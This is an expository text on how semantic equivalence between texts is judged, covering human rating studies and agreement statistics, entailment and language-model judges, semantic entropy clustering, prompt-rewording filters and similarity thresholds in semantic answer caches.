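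W. V. Quine raised a different doubt in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). He could find no way to define synonymy without circularity. One possible definition calls two expressions synonymous if swapping one for the other never turns a true sentence into a false one. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals, as far as anyone knows, so they pass this test in most ordinary sentences although they differ in meaning. Sentences with the word "necessarily" can separate them, because it is necessarily true that every creature with a heart has a heart, but not that every creature with a heart has kidneys. But Quine argued that "necessarily" here means something like "true because of what the words mean", which assumes the notion we wanted to define.

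Quine's argument implies that the instruction "mark the pairs that mean the same" in a rating study relies on a term with no independent definition. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in "In Defense of a Dogma" (1956) that if people sort new cases the same way without having seen a list of the right answers, they must be drawing some distinction. Agreement between raters is therefore evidence that they share a distinction, but it doesn't show which one. For example, two raters who both go by the number of shared words will agree.

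### How the wording of the question changes the answer

In the simplest format, people answer yes or no to whether two items mean the same thing. This sorts pairs directly but doesn't record how close each decision was. In semantic textual similarity, a standard task in language processing, people instead score each pair of texts from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). A score of 4 means that only unimportant details differ. The scores separate nearly equivalent pairs from unrelated ones, but someone then has to choose the lowest score that counts as the same meaning.

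In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) compared similarity scores with yes-or-no paraphrase judgments on the same sentence pairs. An expert in semantics and a student judged 338 pairs that earlier raters had scored between 4 and 5 for similarity, and accepted only 109 (32%) as paraphrases. After discussing their disagreements, they counted the 13 pairs they couldn't settle as non-paraphrases, but accepting all 13 would have raised the share only to 36%. By this stricter standard, a researcher who merged every pair scoring 4 or more would wrongly merge about two thirds of these pairs.

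In a third format, raters read a statement and say how much they agree with it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, used it to check two programs designed to fool text classifiers, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. Both programs replace words with supposed synonyms until the classifier's output changes. If the meaning stays the same, the classifier has made a mistake. But in one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike", and a classifier that switches from positive to negative after those changes may well be right.

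Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" the two texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that this overstates how much meaning survives, because people call two texts similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the message. They instead asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For each combination of program and dataset, ten workers judged each of 100 altered texts, with the differences highlighted. They required an average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70.

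Morris and colleagues don't report ratings of the same texts under both questions, so their data can't be used to measure how much the word "similar" inflates the result. The 338 pairs in PARAPHRASUS support the argument indirectly, since most of them scored high on similarity but were not paraphrases.

The average also hides disagreement among judges. Ten judges average exactly 4 if seven choose 5, two choose 2 and one chooses 1, so a text can pass even though three of the ten think its meaning changed. In the study, only about five of the ten judges, on average, chose the most popular of the five options. A score of 3 is also ambiguous because it can mean that part of the meaning survived or that the judge couldn't tell.

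They then made TextFooler stricter by raising its similarity cut-offs to levels at which people agreed that the meaning survived, and by adding a grammar checker. The average rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, depending on the dataset. The share of texts on which TextFooler fooled the classifier fell from 85.0% to 13.9% for one set of film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% for business reviews. The stricter rules probably also blocked some harmless synonyms, so not all of the lost successes were false merges. The programs and classifiers date from around 2019, but the results show how much a robustness result can depend on who decides that two texts mean the same.

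### Measuring agreement between raters

Two people who answer at random will still agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of pairs on which two raters agree, and p_e is the share expected if each rater gave the same number of yes answers but assigned them to pairs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

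The annotators disagreed on 56 of the 338 pairs, so the observed agreement, p_o, was 282/338, or 0.83. If each annotator said yes to 32% of the pairs, the same share as in the final labels, both would say yes by chance to 0.32 × 0.32 = 10% of them and both would say no to 0.68 × 0.68 = 46%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore about 0.56. Kappa is then about 0.62, close to the 0.63 that Michail and colleagues report.

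Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always give the same answer. Suppose two raters each judge 95 of 100 pairs to have the same meaning, but reject different pairs. They agree on 90 pairs, yet kappa is slightly below zero, because the agreement expected by chance is 90.5 pairs. Neither rater rejected a pair that the other rejected, so their ratings give no evidence about which pairs differ in meaning. A study should therefore report the share of pairs judged the same along with kappa.

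Agreement also depends on the type of rewording. In Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, two language models reworded short texts from a test of gender bias, following a separate instruction for each type of change. Two annotators then judged the results, and a third settled disagreements. The kappas were:

| Type of rewording | ChatGPT's rewordings | DeepSeek's rewordings |
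|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 0.755 | 0.923 |
| Formal style | 0.790 | 0.751 |
| African American English | 0.451 | 0.589 |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 0.507 | 0.332 |
| Synonyms | 0.225 | 0.161 |

Annotators agreed modestly on dialect changes but far less on synonyms, which is surprising because synonym changes seem the simplest. A lopsided share of yes answers doesn't explain the low agreement, since about 62% of DeepSeek's synonym rewordings counted as valid in the end. If both annotators accepted about that many, a kappa of 0.161 means they agreed on roughly 60% of the rewordings, compared with 53% expected by chance.

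These kappas combine agreement on meaning with agreement on whether the rewording followed the instruction and sounded natural. Chataigner and colleagues found that most disagreements were about naturalness. Two people can agree that "purchased" means "bought" but disagree on whether "purchased" sounds natural in a particular sentence. Researchers who want evidence about meaning have to ask about it separately and report agreement on that question.

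Agreement between annotators can't be calculated when only one person judges each item. For *Towards Human Understanding of Paraphrase Types in Large Language Models* (2024, reprinted in Wahle's thesis), Meier, Wahle and colleagues had ChatGPT produce 500 rewordings covering ten types of change, such as a new word order or a different grammatical structure. Each rewording went to one of fifteen students, who judged whether it had approximately the same meaning as the original and whether ChatGPT had made the requested change. The only examples that all fifteen students saw were five hand-made test examples.

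No student got more than one of the test questions wrong. This rules out careless work, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. If every student had a one in ten chance of error on each of five questions, there would still be about a 28% chance that none of the fifteen got more than one wrong. The other 500 rewordings may also have been harder to judge than the test questions, which were made to have clear answers.

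Even good raters can disagree. Wahle argues that some variation between people is part of meaning itself, and that future systems should show uncertainty where people disagree. If half the raters take "club" to mean a nightclub, a majority vote hides the useful fact that the pair is ambiguous. For an invariance class, it is safer to leave such pairs out or add enough context to make the meaning clear.

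### A manual check of automatic scores

Many studies rely on automatic scores because human ratings are slow and expensive. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that compared the two. Six teams altered texts to fool classifiers that detect misinformation. The altered texts were supposed to keep their meaning, and the organisers checked this with BLEURT, a model that rates from 0 to 1 how well one text preserves the meaning of another.

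For the manual check, the organisers drew 100 successful alterations per team from the fact-checking task, in which a classifier decides whether a passage of evidence supports a claim. One participant and one organiser judged each text, with the differences highlighted, and chose between "preserves the meaning", "changes the meaning" and "makes no sense". Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52, and a third person settled conflicts. The table shows the results alongside the average BLEURT scores for the same task and classifier.

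| Team | Average BLEURT score | Share judged to preserve the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SINAI | 0.89 | 99% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.84 | 7% |
| OpenFact | 0.82 | 11% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.78 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | 0.68 | 14% |

A score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of the texts kept their meaning, so 0.82 and 11% don't necessarily contradict each other. The order of the teams is clearer evidence of a disagreement. BLEURT placed TextTrojaners and OpenFact above MMU_NLP, while the annotators found that MMU_NLP almost always preserved the meaning and the other two almost never did. MMU_NLP and SINAI replaced characters, in SINAI's case with look-alikes such as the digit 1 for the letter l, and a reader still recognises the original word. OpenFact and TextTrojaners replaced whole words, and in fact-checking a new date or place is enough to change the claim.

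*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) gives two figures for how often the OpenFact team's alterations preserved meaning. The first, 0.11, matches the organisers' check, in which 11 of 100 complete texts kept their meaning. The second, about 15%, is the share of single changes within a text that fully preserved the meaning, based on the team's own reading of a subset whose size the paper doesn't state. About half of the changes in that subset introduced false information, as when "Teck was a professional athlete" became "Teck was a professional maid". About a quarter negated the original, and a tenth failed in other ways.

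Lewoniewski and colleagues point out that their texts averaged six sentences, so most of a text could keep its meaning when one sentence changed. They suggest that this made BLEURT's scores misleading. According to them, BLEURT splits long texts into sentences and averages the sentence scores. If five sentences are unchanged and score 1, and the sixth now states the opposite and scores 0.1, the average is still 0.85. The average reflects how much of the text kept its meaning, but a single reversed sentence can change which class the text belongs in.

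### How far a set of ratings reaches

A careful rating study can show that two texts are equivalent in meaning for its raters and the question they answered. It is harder to show this for a large class of texts. A class of 100 wordings contains 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and rating them all would cost $2,970 at the rate Morris and colleagues paid, which was six cents to each of ten judges per pair. Comparing every wording with a single reference takes only 99 comparisons, but two wordings that match the reference may not match each other. For example, one rater may match "We met at the club" with "We met at the nightclub", and another may match it with "We met at the sports club", but nobody would say that the last two mean the same thing.

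Researchers can also have people rate a random sample of pairs. If raters find no mismatches in 300 pairs, the true share of mismatches is probably below 1%, since a share of 1% would produce a sample with no mismatches only about 5% of the time. But 1% of 4,950 pairs is still about 50 pairs wrongly treated as having the same meaning, and the estimate applies only to the kinds of wording sampled. If a language model wrote all the wordings, they may lack the spelling mistakes and half-finished sentences of real users.

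Adding raters doesn't help if they all lack the same knowledge. People who have never heard of acetaminophen may all say that a question about it differs in meaning from the same question about paracetamol. Doctors would know that these are two names for one drug, but McCreery and colleagues found that even doctors disagree about some pairs of questions.

Dialect raises the same difficulty. None of the three annotators in *Say It Another Way* had expertise in African American English, and two weren't native speakers of English. They worked from written descriptions of the dialect's features, such as the habitual "be". In African American English, "They be walking" means they often walk, while "They walking" means they are walking now. A rater who doesn't know this could accept both as rewordings of "They are walking", and a second rater who doesn't know it either would agree.

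## Entailment models and language models as judges

Asking people about every pair of texts becomes expensive as a class grows, so researchers often use a model instead. This equivalence judge can be a small model trained for the task or a general language model given an instruction. Its verdict predicts what competent people would say, so we need to know how often it is right. We also need a rule for grouping texts into classes based on the verdicts about pairs, and different rules can produce different classes from the same verdicts.

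### Grouping texts by mutual entailment

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "She took two tablets at 8 p.m." entails "She took some tablets in the evening", but not the other way round, because the second sentence doesn't specify the number of tablets or the hour. Bidirectional entailment treats two texts as the same in meaning if each entails the other, since neither then adds any information. A natural language inference (NLI) model can run this test. It reads two texts in order and gives probabilities for three labels: entailment, contradiction, and neutral, which means that the first text doesn't settle whether the second is true.

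Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar built a clustering procedure on this test in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it in a 2024 paper in *Nature* on detecting false answers from language models. It works as follows:

1. The first text starts the first class.
2. The next text is compared with one member of an existing class, usually the first. The judge decides whether the new text entails the member and whether the member entails the new text.
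3. If the answer is yes both times, the new text joins that class. Otherwise step 2 repeats with the next class.
4. If no class accepts the text, it starts a class of its own.

Ten texts need 9 comparisons if they all match and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison is made in both directions. The judge in the 2023 paper was a version of DeBERTa, a small language model, trained to recognise entailment. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues also used GPT-3.5, and they gave it the question along with the two answers. The question matters because "Paris" alone is not a claim, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris."

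The inventors of the procedure wanted to group a model's answers to a single question. (Researchers now also use it to filter reworded prompts, which brings further problems.) From the groups they calculated semantic entropy, a measure of how much the answers differ in meaning:

H = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

The sum runs over the classes, and p(C) is the share of answers in class C, or the class's share of the probability if the model's probabilities are available. Suppose a model answers the question about the daily dose of paracetamol ten times. Six answers give 4 g in various wordings, three give 3 g and one gives 2 g. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.90. If each of the ten answers counted as a separate meaning, the entropy would be 2.30, which would greatly overstate the model's uncertainty.

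The judge's errors can raise or lower the entropy. Falsely splitting the six correct answers into two groups of three raises it to 1.31, and falsely merging the 3 g and 2 g answers lowers it to 0.67. Small samples also lower the entropy because they miss rare meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) confirmed this effect for samples of ten in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. A judge's false splits can therefore cancel the effect of a small sample and leave the entropy about right by chance.

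Correcting for the missing meanings can magnify a judge's errors. One standard estimate of the true number of meanings is kn/(n − f), where n is the number of answers, k the number of classes and f the number of classes with a single member. In the paracetamol example, the estimate is 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3. If the judge wrongly puts each of two 4 g answers in its own class, k rises to 5 and f to 3. The estimate then rises to about 7.1, because more single-member classes imply more meanings that have not yet appeared.

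### Why the order of comparison matters

A perfect judge of entailment would sort texts into the same classes whatever order it compared them in. If A and B entail each other, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) proves this for the relation "one text is true if and only if the other is". The "if and only if" has to hold in every possible situation, since otherwise any two true sentences would count as the same. Even then, sentences with different meanings can count as the same. "Seven is a prime number" and "Two plus two is four" are both true in every possible situation, so in strict logic each entails the other.

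Real judges don't reason this strictly, and their verdicts need not be transitive. Take four instructions for a medicine:

- A: "Take it in the evening."
- B: "Take it at night."
- C: "Take it at bedtime."
- D: "Take it just before you fall asleep."

Suppose a judge accepts A–B, B–C and C–D as equivalent and rejects the other three pairs. Each verdict is reasonable by itself.

If the texts arrive in the order A, B, C, D, then B joins A. C does not match A, so it starts a second class, which D joins. If they arrive in the order B, A, C, D, then A and C both join B, and D starts a second class. A third option is to use connected components, which merge all texts linked by a chain of matches. This puts all four texts in one class.

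| Procedure | Classes | Verdicts contradicted | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order A, B, C, D | {A, B}, {C, D} | 1 of 6 | 0.69 |
| Order B, A, C, D | {A, B, C}, {D} | 2 of 6 | 0.56 |
| Connected components | {A, B, C, D} | 3 of 6 | 0 |

No grouping can agree with all six verdicts. We could choose the grouping that contradicts the fewest verdicts, but that requires a verdict on every pair, and no known fast method always finds the best grouping for large sets. Liu writes that Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their classes depend on the order of the texts. An easy check is to shuffle the texts, run the procedure again and count how many pairs change from "same" to "different" or back.

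### Methods that keep degrees of similarity

Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the texts as points in a network instead of sorting them into classes. Each pair of texts has a link whose weight depends on the judge's verdicts. In McCabe and colleagues' version, the verdict in each direction adds 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, so the weight w lies between 0 and 2. The method then calculates how heat would spread through the network in a fixed time t. Heat flows faster between two texts when the link between them is stronger.

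In symbols, W is the matrix of weights, D is a diagonal matrix with the total weight at each text, and L = D − W. The heat kernel is K = e^(−tL). After scaling K so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1, the entropy is −Σ λ log λ. For two texts, L has the eigenvalues 0 and 2w, so K has the eigenvalues 1 and e^(−2tw) before scaling. With t = 0.3, the value that McCabe and colleagues use, the results are:

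| Verdicts in the two directions | Weight w | Kernel language entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment | 2 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Entailment, neutral | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Neutral, neutral | 1 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Contradiction, contradiction | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Semantic entropy gives the same value to a pair of answers that contradict each other and a pair in which one answer merely adds a detail, but kernel language entropy gives them different values. However, it doesn't give a score of zero to two texts that fully match, so its scores are mainly useful for ranking questions by uncertainty. It also doesn't sort texts into groups, so anyone who needs an invariance class still has to choose a cutoff.

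Liu's method does produce classes. It uses a language model as the judge and assumes that the judge links two equivalent texts with probability p and two different texts with a lower probability q. After the judge has compared every pair, spectral clustering uses the eigenvectors of L as coordinates for the texts and groups the texts that lie close together. Texts with mostly the same links get similar coordinates, so one wrong link has little effect. The researcher has to choose the number of classes or estimate it separately.

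To measure p and q, Liu needed texts whose meaning was certain, so Liu used sentences that list the hobbies of a man called John. Two sentences mean the same thing if they list the same hobbies, even in a different order.

| Judge | Equivalent pairs linked (p) | Different pairs linked (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 96% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 87% | 7% |
| Phi-3.5 | 67% | 1% |
| Command R | 61% | 5% |
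| Ministral-3B | 99% | 77% |
| Llama | 17% | 0% |

These models are small or old, and current ones may do much better on such a simple task. The last two rows still show that a single accuracy figure describes a judge poorly. Ministral calls nearly every pair equivalent and Llama calls nearly every pair different, yet on a test where half the pairs are equivalent, Ministral would be right 61% of the time and Llama about 59%.

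GPT-3.5-turbo's rates also show the advantage of spectral clustering over connected components. With two classes of ten texts each, about seven of the 100 cross-class pairs will have a wrong link, and the chance of having none is below 0.1%. One wrong link merges the classes, so connected components will almost certainly fail. But each text has about eight links within its own class and fewer than one to the other class, so the two groups remain easy to see. In Liu's simulations, the estimated entropy was usually close to the true value when p exceeded q by more than 0.4.

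Liu's theory assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, but errors that come from a gap in the judge's knowledge are correlated. A judge that has not learned that acetaminophen and paracetamol are the same drug will reject every pair of questions that differ in the name. The links then form two cleanly separated groups, one for each name, and no analysis of the links can reveal the mistake.

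### How often automatic judges agree with people

McCabe and colleagues compared several clustering methods with a human annotator's groupings. They collected POTATO, a set of 131 questions with more than one correct answer, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and the annotator sorted the answers by meaning. The table shows part of the comparison. The embedding methods group answers that lie within a set cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of their neighbours. Normalised mutual information measures how well one grouping predicts the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

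| Method | Pairs judged like the annotator, several meanings | Normalised mutual information, several meanings | Pairs judged like the annotator, one meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional entailment, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Bidirectional entailment, NLI model | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Embeddings, distance 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
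| Embeddings, distance 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

"Several meanings" refers to questions where the annotator found more than one meaning among GPT-4o-mini's answers. On these, the NLI model agreed with the annotator on slightly more pairs, while GPT-4o-mini did better on mutual information. The first three rows are too close to rank, given so few questions and no margins of error. The embedding method gets much worse as its distance limit grows, so the limit has to be chosen carefully, and a new dataset may need a different one.

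The last column is puzzling. If all answers to a question mean the same thing, a looser limit should group more of them together and bring the method closer to the annotator. But the reported agreement hardly changes, and mutual information on these questions falls from 0.65 to 0.25. The way the method treats outliers might explain this, but the other columns are safer to rely on.

Even there, agreement on about 85% of pairs is weak evidence that a model can judge prompts. The questions could be answered in a few words, while prompts are often longer and can differ in more ways. There was also only one annotator, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers it later judged, which may have made the task easier for it.

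Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested judges on pairs of responses to open-ended prompts, such as requests for creative writing. They used human verdicts on 1,100 pairs, training a small classifier on 1,000 and testing it on the other 100. It matched the human verdict on 78% of the test pairs, and an earlier classifier built from the same kind of data reached 79%. GPT-4o and o1-mini, which received only written instructions, did worse than both. With 100 test pairs, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the one-point difference between the two classifiers could be due to chance.

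The small classifiers may have done better because they learned how the annotators applied the instructions, not because they understand meaning better. The instructions asked whether the second response would give a reader substantially new information, so annotators had to decide how much is "substantial". A classifier can learn their threshold from 1,000 examples, but the instructions don't give a prompted model that threshold. GPT-4o and o1-mini are also from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models.

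Li and colleagues trained a second classifier for solutions to maths problems. On 200 test pairs, it matched the labels of another language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 89% of the time. Because this measures agreement between two models, it doesn't show an improvement on the 78%. We would need human labels to know how often either model is right.

### Factual equivalence

Automatic judges can also fail because they apply the wrong standard. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that this holds back all methods that measure uncertainty by comparing answers. These methods compare answers in pairs and then combine the comparisons into one number. Researchers have worked mostly on how to combine the comparisons, and have made the comparisons themselves with models built for other tasks. Hoche and colleagues want the comparison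 to measure factual equivalence, meaning that two texts give the same answer to the question at hand.

They tested the borrowed methods on pairs of answers whose correct verdict they knew, and later tested their own encoder (a model that computes embeddings) on the same pairs. The scores below are averages on a scale where 1 means "the same".

| Pairs of answers | Right verdict | Borrowed method | Its score | New encoder |
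|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence with the key fact changed | Different | General sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Different facts, same last four words | Different | Language model's internal states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answer | Same | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | Same | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |

In one pair of the first kind, one sentence names Charles Darwin as the author of *The Origin of Species* and the other names Alfred Wallace. The general encoder gives the pair a high score because nearly all the words match. For the same reason, it can mistake a question about a daily dose for one about a single dose.

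In the third row, one short answer is "Charles Darwin." and its longer partner adds that he published the book in 1859. The short answer doesn't entail the date, so an NLI model is right to reject entailment in that direction. The two texts therefore differ under mutual entailment, and they match only for someone who asked who wrote the book. Hoche and colleagues explain the low score by this one-way relation. But the score averages both directions, and if the long answers reliably entailed the short ones, it could not fall below 0.5. The score is 0.29, so the NLI model must often reject entailment in the valid direction too. A likely reason is that it learned from complete sentences and handles fragments badly, which would also explain the fourth row.

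To train a better encoder, Hoche and colleagues inferred verdicts on pairs of answers from marks given to individual answers. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 3,160 questions ten times, and a larger model marked each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer. Two correct answers to the same question should mean the same thing, and a correct answer should differ in meaning from an incorrect one. Two incorrect answers may or may not agree, so the researchers left those pairs out. A question needed at least two correct answers and one incorrect one to be usable, and 1,720 questions met this requirement.

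Each training example has three answers to the same question: a correct answer a, another correct answer b and an incorrect answer c. The encoder reads each answer together with the question and computes an embedding. Training then reduces the loss

max(0, cos(a, c) − cos(a, b) + 0.2)

If the two correct answers have a similarity of 0.9 and the incorrect one has a similarity of 0.8 to a, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the incorrect answer's similarity to a drops to 0.7. The incorrect answer shares the topic and often most of the words with the correct ones, so the encoder has to use the differing fact to tell them apart.

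The benefit of training the encoder depends on these near misses. Hoche and colleagues measured it by AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, where guessing gives 0.5. Training raised the AUROC of one uncertainty measure from 0.679 to 0.759. When the incorrect answers came from other questions, it reached only 0.705. Training on matching pairs alone gave 0.650, which is lower than before training.

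They put the encoder into seven versions of existing measures and tested each on 18 combinations of a model and a dataset, none of which they had used in training. Scores improved in 120 of the 126 cases. The average score for semantic entropy rose from 0.610 to 0.726, and the highest average score for any measure rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Comparing the answers to a question took about 0.03 seconds instead of more than one second, because the encoder reads each answer once rather than every pair.

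These gains are large and consistent, but they are in spotting wrong answers, and better judgement of sameness is only one possible cause. Training pulled together correct answers, but not incorrect answers that agree. If the encoder gives higher similarities to answers that look correct, a model's correct answers will appear more consistent, and AUROC will rise even if the encoder is no better at judging sameness. Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder learns equivalence and not truth. Their evidence is one pair of incorrect answers, "The capital of France is Madrid" and "Madrid is the capital of France", which scored 0.980. Both sentences use the same words, so even simple word matching would pair them. A stronger test would compare the encoder's scores with human verdicts on many pairs of wrong answers that agree in different words and many that disagree.

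The training method also assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. This assumption fails for questions like those in POTATO, where two different Beethoven pieces are both correct. The results depend on the similarity cut-off as well. Hoche and colleagues counted two answers as the same if their similarity was above 0.5, but their average scores for a changed fact (0.45) and for a bare reference answer (0.57) were both close to 0.5. When they raised the cut-off to 0.7, the AUROC of one version of semantic entropy rose from 0.724 to 0.751.

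### Filtering reworded prompts

Researchers who need many wordings of a prompt often have a language model write them and use judges to remove those that change the meaning. One filter from October 2026 keeps a rewording only if two language-model judges both accept it and an entailment model assigns a probability above 0.75 to entailment in each direction.

Entailment is an awkward test for prompts because questions and commands can't be true or false. We can extend the idea by saying that one question entails another if every full answer to the first also answers the second. This is close to the criterion McCreery and colleagues used for medical questions. Requiring it in both directions would exclude their one-way pairs, such as the two questions about alcohol after an antibiotic. But NLI models learn mainly from pairs of statements, so they may not apply anything like this definition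 to questions. We can also read the probability of 0.75 as a 75% chance that the rewording is good only if someone has checked the model's probabilities against human verdicts on similar prompts.

Requiring several judges to agree that a pair is equivalent reduces false merges but increases false splits. Suppose two judges each have GPT-3.5-turbo's rates from Liu's simulation, accepting 87% of equivalent pairs and 7% of different ones. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.5%, of the different pairs. But they also both accept only 0.87 × 0.87, or 76%, of the equivalent pairs, so the filter rejects about a quarter of the good rewordings. A third independent judge with the same rates would cut these figures to 0.03% and 66%.

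Adding judges reduces false merges much less if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose every judge wrongly accepts the same 5% of the pairs that differ in meaning, and the judges err independently on the rest, so that each judge's overall error rate is still 7%. Two judges together then accept 5.04% of the pairs that differ in meaning, about ten times as many as if all their errors were independent. A third judge lowers this to 5.00%, and adding more judges can't lower it below 5%.

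Language models used as judges are likely to share errors. They learn from much the same text, so they tend to lack the same rare facts and may all wrongly treat two questions as equivalent because most of their words match. The judges may also be related to the model that wrote a rewording, in which case whatever made that model choose a bad synonym can make them accept it. An entailment model should help because it is a different kind of judge, but shared words can mislead it too.

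The filter also wrongly rejects some kinds of prompts more often than others. If NLI models treat prompts as they treated answers in Hoche and colleagues' tests, a filter with a limit of 0.75 will remove many rewordings that are much shorter or longer than the original. The remaining prompts will then vary less than the ways real people ask the question, and a model that handles them consistently may still handle the removed ones inconsistently.

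People therefore need to check random samples of both the accepted and the rejected rewordings. It also helps to plant pairs that are known to differ in meaning, such as the questions about how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day and how much at once, and to count how many pass every test. This is especially useful when bad rewordings are rare, because a random sample of accepted prompts might then contain none.

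## Similarity thresholds in deployed answer caches

Researchers who filter reworded prompts can check a sample by hand before using them. In a semantic cache, a program has to make the same kind of judgement while a user waits, and usually nobody checks it. The cache stores answers that a language model has already given and reuses them for later prompts that are similar enough, which saves the cost and delay of running the model again. According to Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, the cloud platforms that use such caches include AWS Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba Higress. A typical cache handles a new prompt as follows:

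1. An embedding model computes the prompt's embedding.
2. The cache finds the stored prompt whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it.
3. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, the user gets the stored answer. This is a hit.
4. Otherwise it is a miss. The language model answers, and the cache stores the new prompt with its embedding and answer.

Every cache hit treats a new prompt as equivalent to an earlier one. If the two actually differ in meaning (a false merge), the user gets the answer to a different question. This is worse than failing to match two equivalent prompts (a false split), which only leads to an extra run of the model.

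### Valid hits

Zhang and colleagues call a hit valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the new prompt, including the facts it asks for and any constraints or instructions. Validity depends on the answer as well as the prompts. If two people ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps and the stored answer is the Matterhorn, the prompts match but the hit is invalid because the tallest is Mont Blanc. An answer can also go out of date. "What's the day today?" and "What day is it today?" mean the same thing, but an answer stored on Monday is wrong on Tuesday.

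A cache hit can also be valid when the prompts differ in meaning. For example, a full answer to the more general of McCreery and colleagues' two questions about drinking alcohol after an antibiotic also covers the specific one. A stored prompt and all the prompts its answer satisfies form an invariance class for reusing that answer, but the classes of two stored prompts can overlap.

### Three verdicts on fixed thresholds

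Early caches applied one threshold to every prompt, and three papers from 2024 disagree about how well this works. Regmi and Pun (2024), in *GPT Semantic Cache*, recommend a threshold of 0.8. They stored 8,000 questions with answers on topics such as Python and shipping, then sent 2,000 test questions they had generated. Depending on the topic, 61.6% to 68.8% of the test questions were hits. They report that more than 97% of hits were valid, but their counts show 1,265 out of 1,322, or 95.7%, and only one of the four topics exceeds 97%.

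In *MeanCache*, Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) found that the threshold of 0.7 suggested for GPTCache, a widely used open-source cache, was too low. On test data with equal numbers of duplicate and non-duplicate queries, the threshold with the highest F-score was 0.83 for the embedding model MPNet and 0.78 for another, Albert. The F-score balances precision (the share of hits that are valid) against recall (the share of duplicates that the cache catches). A medical service would want a higher threshold, because a wrong answer there does far more harm than an extra run of the model.

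Precision also fell when fewer queries were duplicates. At a similarity threshold of 0.83, precision was 0.92 on the balanced data but 0.72 in a trial where only 300 of 1,000 queries repeated a stored one. The lower share of duplicates explains part of this drop. The reported precision and accuracy imply that the cache accepted about 88% of the duplicates and 8% of the other queries in the balanced data. At those rates, precision would be about 0.83 if only 30% of queries were duplicates. The rest of the drop must have another cause, perhaps that the cache compared each new query with 1,000 stored ones, any of which might be similar by chance.

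The third paper, *InstCache* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), ran GPTCache on English prompts that real people had typed to ChatGPT, taken from the WildChat dataset. It then asked the language model DeepSeek V3 whether the prompts in each hit would have similar answers. DeepSeek V3 rejected 29.9% of the hits at a similarity threshold of 0.9 and 33.6% at 0.95. In one rejected hit, a question about Alan Turing's views on consciousness had matched one about Hugh Everett's.

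| Study | Prompts | Threshold | Prompts that were hits | Hits judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regmi and Pun | Generated questions | 0.8 | 66% | 96% |
| Gill and colleagues, GPTCache | Benchmark, 30% repeats | 0.7 | 49% | 52% |
| Gill and colleagues, MeanCache | Benchmark, 30% repeats | 0.83 | 32% | 72% |
| Zou and colleagues | Real prompts, replayed | 0.9 | 22% | 70% |
| Zou and colleagues | Real prompts, replayed | 0.95 | 18% | 66% |

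The last two rows are odd, since a stricter threshold should leave a larger share of valid hits. If the hits at 0.95 were the closest of those at 0.9, only about 15% of the hits removed by the stricter threshold were mismatches. The two runs may not be comparable, though, because a stricter cache has more misses and so stores more prompts. DeepSeek V3's verdicts are also only a rough guide to validity. It accepted the two questions about what day it is, which mean the same thing but need a new answer every day.

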